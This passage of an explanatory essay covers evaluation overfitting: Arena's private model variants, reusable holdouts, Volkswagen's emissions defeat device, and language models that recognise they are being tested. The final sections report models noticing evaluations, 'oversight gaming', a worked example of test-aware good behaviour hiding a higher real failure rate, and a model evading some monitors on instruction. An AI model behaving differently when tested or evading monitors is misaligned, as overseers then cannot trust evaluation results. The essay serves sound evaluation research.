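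Usually, though, a developer submits a slightly different controller each time, so the operator can't simply add up the results. The operator can instead require the first controller that passes to pass a second test on new landings, with no further retries. This reduces the chance of approving a borderline controller from 53% to about 2%.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by scores calculated from user votes. A user enters a prompt and votes for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Developers may test unreleased models there under anonymous labels. The site publishes results only for publicly available models, so a developer can test many variants and release the highest-scoring one.

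*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how much developers used this option. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The team found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4's release, and 43 including the image leaderboard. They found 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

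They also entered models themselves. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, the best of several variants scored far above their average. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this gap, about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 in its main text.

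Arena rejected much of this. Its operators wrote that the size of the simulated gain depended entirely on how different the researchers had assumed the variants to be. By their own analysis, choosing the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and even that gain disappears as new users vote. They added that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap. In their view, any developer may test variants, larger companies simply have more of them, and helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the dispute, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants.

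That distinction explains most of the disagreement. The scores of Cohere's identical copies had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. If more votes halved the noise, it would score about 10 points too high, close to the operators' figure. Luck can therefore move a model past a few competitors, but gains of 50 or 100 points would have to come mainly from variants that voters actually prefer.

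If a leaderboard is meant to measure voters' preferences, the operators are right that it should reward such variants. But readers often take the score as a measure of general ability. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had also done well with users. New votes correct for luck, but not for a model that voters like for the wrong reasons.

Private testing also gives developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's prompts, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. The operators object that this doesn't show an equal gain on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard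 has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment still illustrates how training on data that resembles a test can raise the test score without improving much else.

### Fresh data, fewer attempts and the reusable holdout

Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. With all 27 scores, a reader could see whether the released model was typical or the luckiest of a large group.

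The operators chose fresh data instead. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants in private. If one is released, its score is preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release. This works like the confirmation test for the landing controller and probably removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't show how many variants the developer tried.

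Many developers have only one fixed set of test cases and use it repeatedly. Even an honest developer can then be misled by the results, because each one influences what the developer tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random features each and gave every case a random label. Half of the cases were for training and half were a holdout, a set reserved for testing. They kept the features that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined the best 500. The resulting predictor was right more than 63% of the time on both the training cases and the holdout, but it would be right only 50% of the time on new cases because the labels were random.

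Their remedy, the reusable holdout, places a program between the analyst and the reserved cases:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program calculates its score on the training cases and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The analyst already knew this number, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the holdout.
3. If the scores are further apart, the program returns the holdout score with a little random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
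4. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

In the experiment, "close" meant within about 4 percentage points. For a model that scores 80% in training, the program would report 80% if the holdout score were 78%, but about 65% if the holdout score were 65%. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't find its exact value by trial and error. With this program, the procedure no longer overfitted to the holdout. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided the analyst's models don't overfit the training cases too often.

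Their other method limits the number of different answers an analyst could receive, and the same reasoning applies to a deployment gate. If the gate reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer stops at the first pass, then the developer has seen only "fail" before each new attempt and can't have tailored its changes to particular test cases. The chance of a false approval is then at most the chance for one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts, even if the gate uses the same cases every time. If the gate also reports which cases failed, the developer can fix those, and this bound no longer holds. Withholding the details makes it harder for the developer to improve the agent, so an operator may want one set of cases for repairs and another for approval.

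Organisers of machine learning competitions have the same problem with their public rankings, so they often round the scores they report and limit how often a team may resubmit. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call these measures poorly understood and propose an algorithm with a proven guarantee, which also worked well on real competition submissions.

All these methods assume that later cases come from the same source as the test cases, so they don't protect against a change in conditions or a system that behaves differently when someone is testing it.

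### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-known systems of that kind were Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators used to approve diesel cars mainly by measuring their exhaust in a laboratory while they ran on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation. The EPA said that software in the company's four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015 recognised the official test and ran the full emission controls only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The notice covered nearly half a million cars in the United States.

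Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed this, because the cars passed it every time. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen models on the road with portable measuring equipment, and in May 2014 they reported emissions far above the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014. California's regulator tested the recalled cars and found they still exceeded the limit. According to the notice, Volkswagen admitted what the software did only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.

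A week after the notice, the EPA told manufacturers it might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably encounter in normal use. The European Union had already been preparing a road test, and made it compulsory for new types of car from September 2017. Testers drive the car in ordinary traffic in towns, on country roads and on motorways, with measuring equipment attached.

At first, the EU allowed diesel cars to emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in road tests, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. The rules also set ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, so road tests don't cover all normal driving. They still cover much more of it than laboratory tests do, and they are much better evidence because they measure the car in the conditions the limit was meant for.

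### Language models that notice a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and developers now regularly report this. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had often remarked that the extreme scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real case.

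In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The model's internal activity also largely distinguished tests from real use. So far this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 was often aware of being tested or graded but did not always say so. Counting how often a model says it is being tested therefore gives only a lower bound on how often it notices.

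OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded or monitored. It says this reasoning is harmless in itself, but that a model needs it to get around monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separately counts "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. The company says its tests found the model better aligned than its predecessor, but that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, said that because the model noticed tests more often, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to the news site Transformer.

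Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 10% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The measured rate is then 0.2 × 10% = 2%, and the model passes a gate with a limit of 5%. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the 2% figure. If recognising a test had no effect on the model's behaviour, the measured rate would be the correct 10%. The developer therefore has to know both how often a model notices a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

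The closest equivalent of a road test is to measure what a model does in ordinary work. OpenAI approximated this by simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from its employees. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The company also monitors the released model whenever it uses tools. This can find problems that no test provoked, but only after the model has started work, and according to the same report, the model could evade some monitors when researchers instructed it to.

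Outsiders have less to work with than the West Virginia researchers, who could test a car by driving it on the road. Outsiders can test a released model, but the records of its ordinary use belong to the company and its customers.
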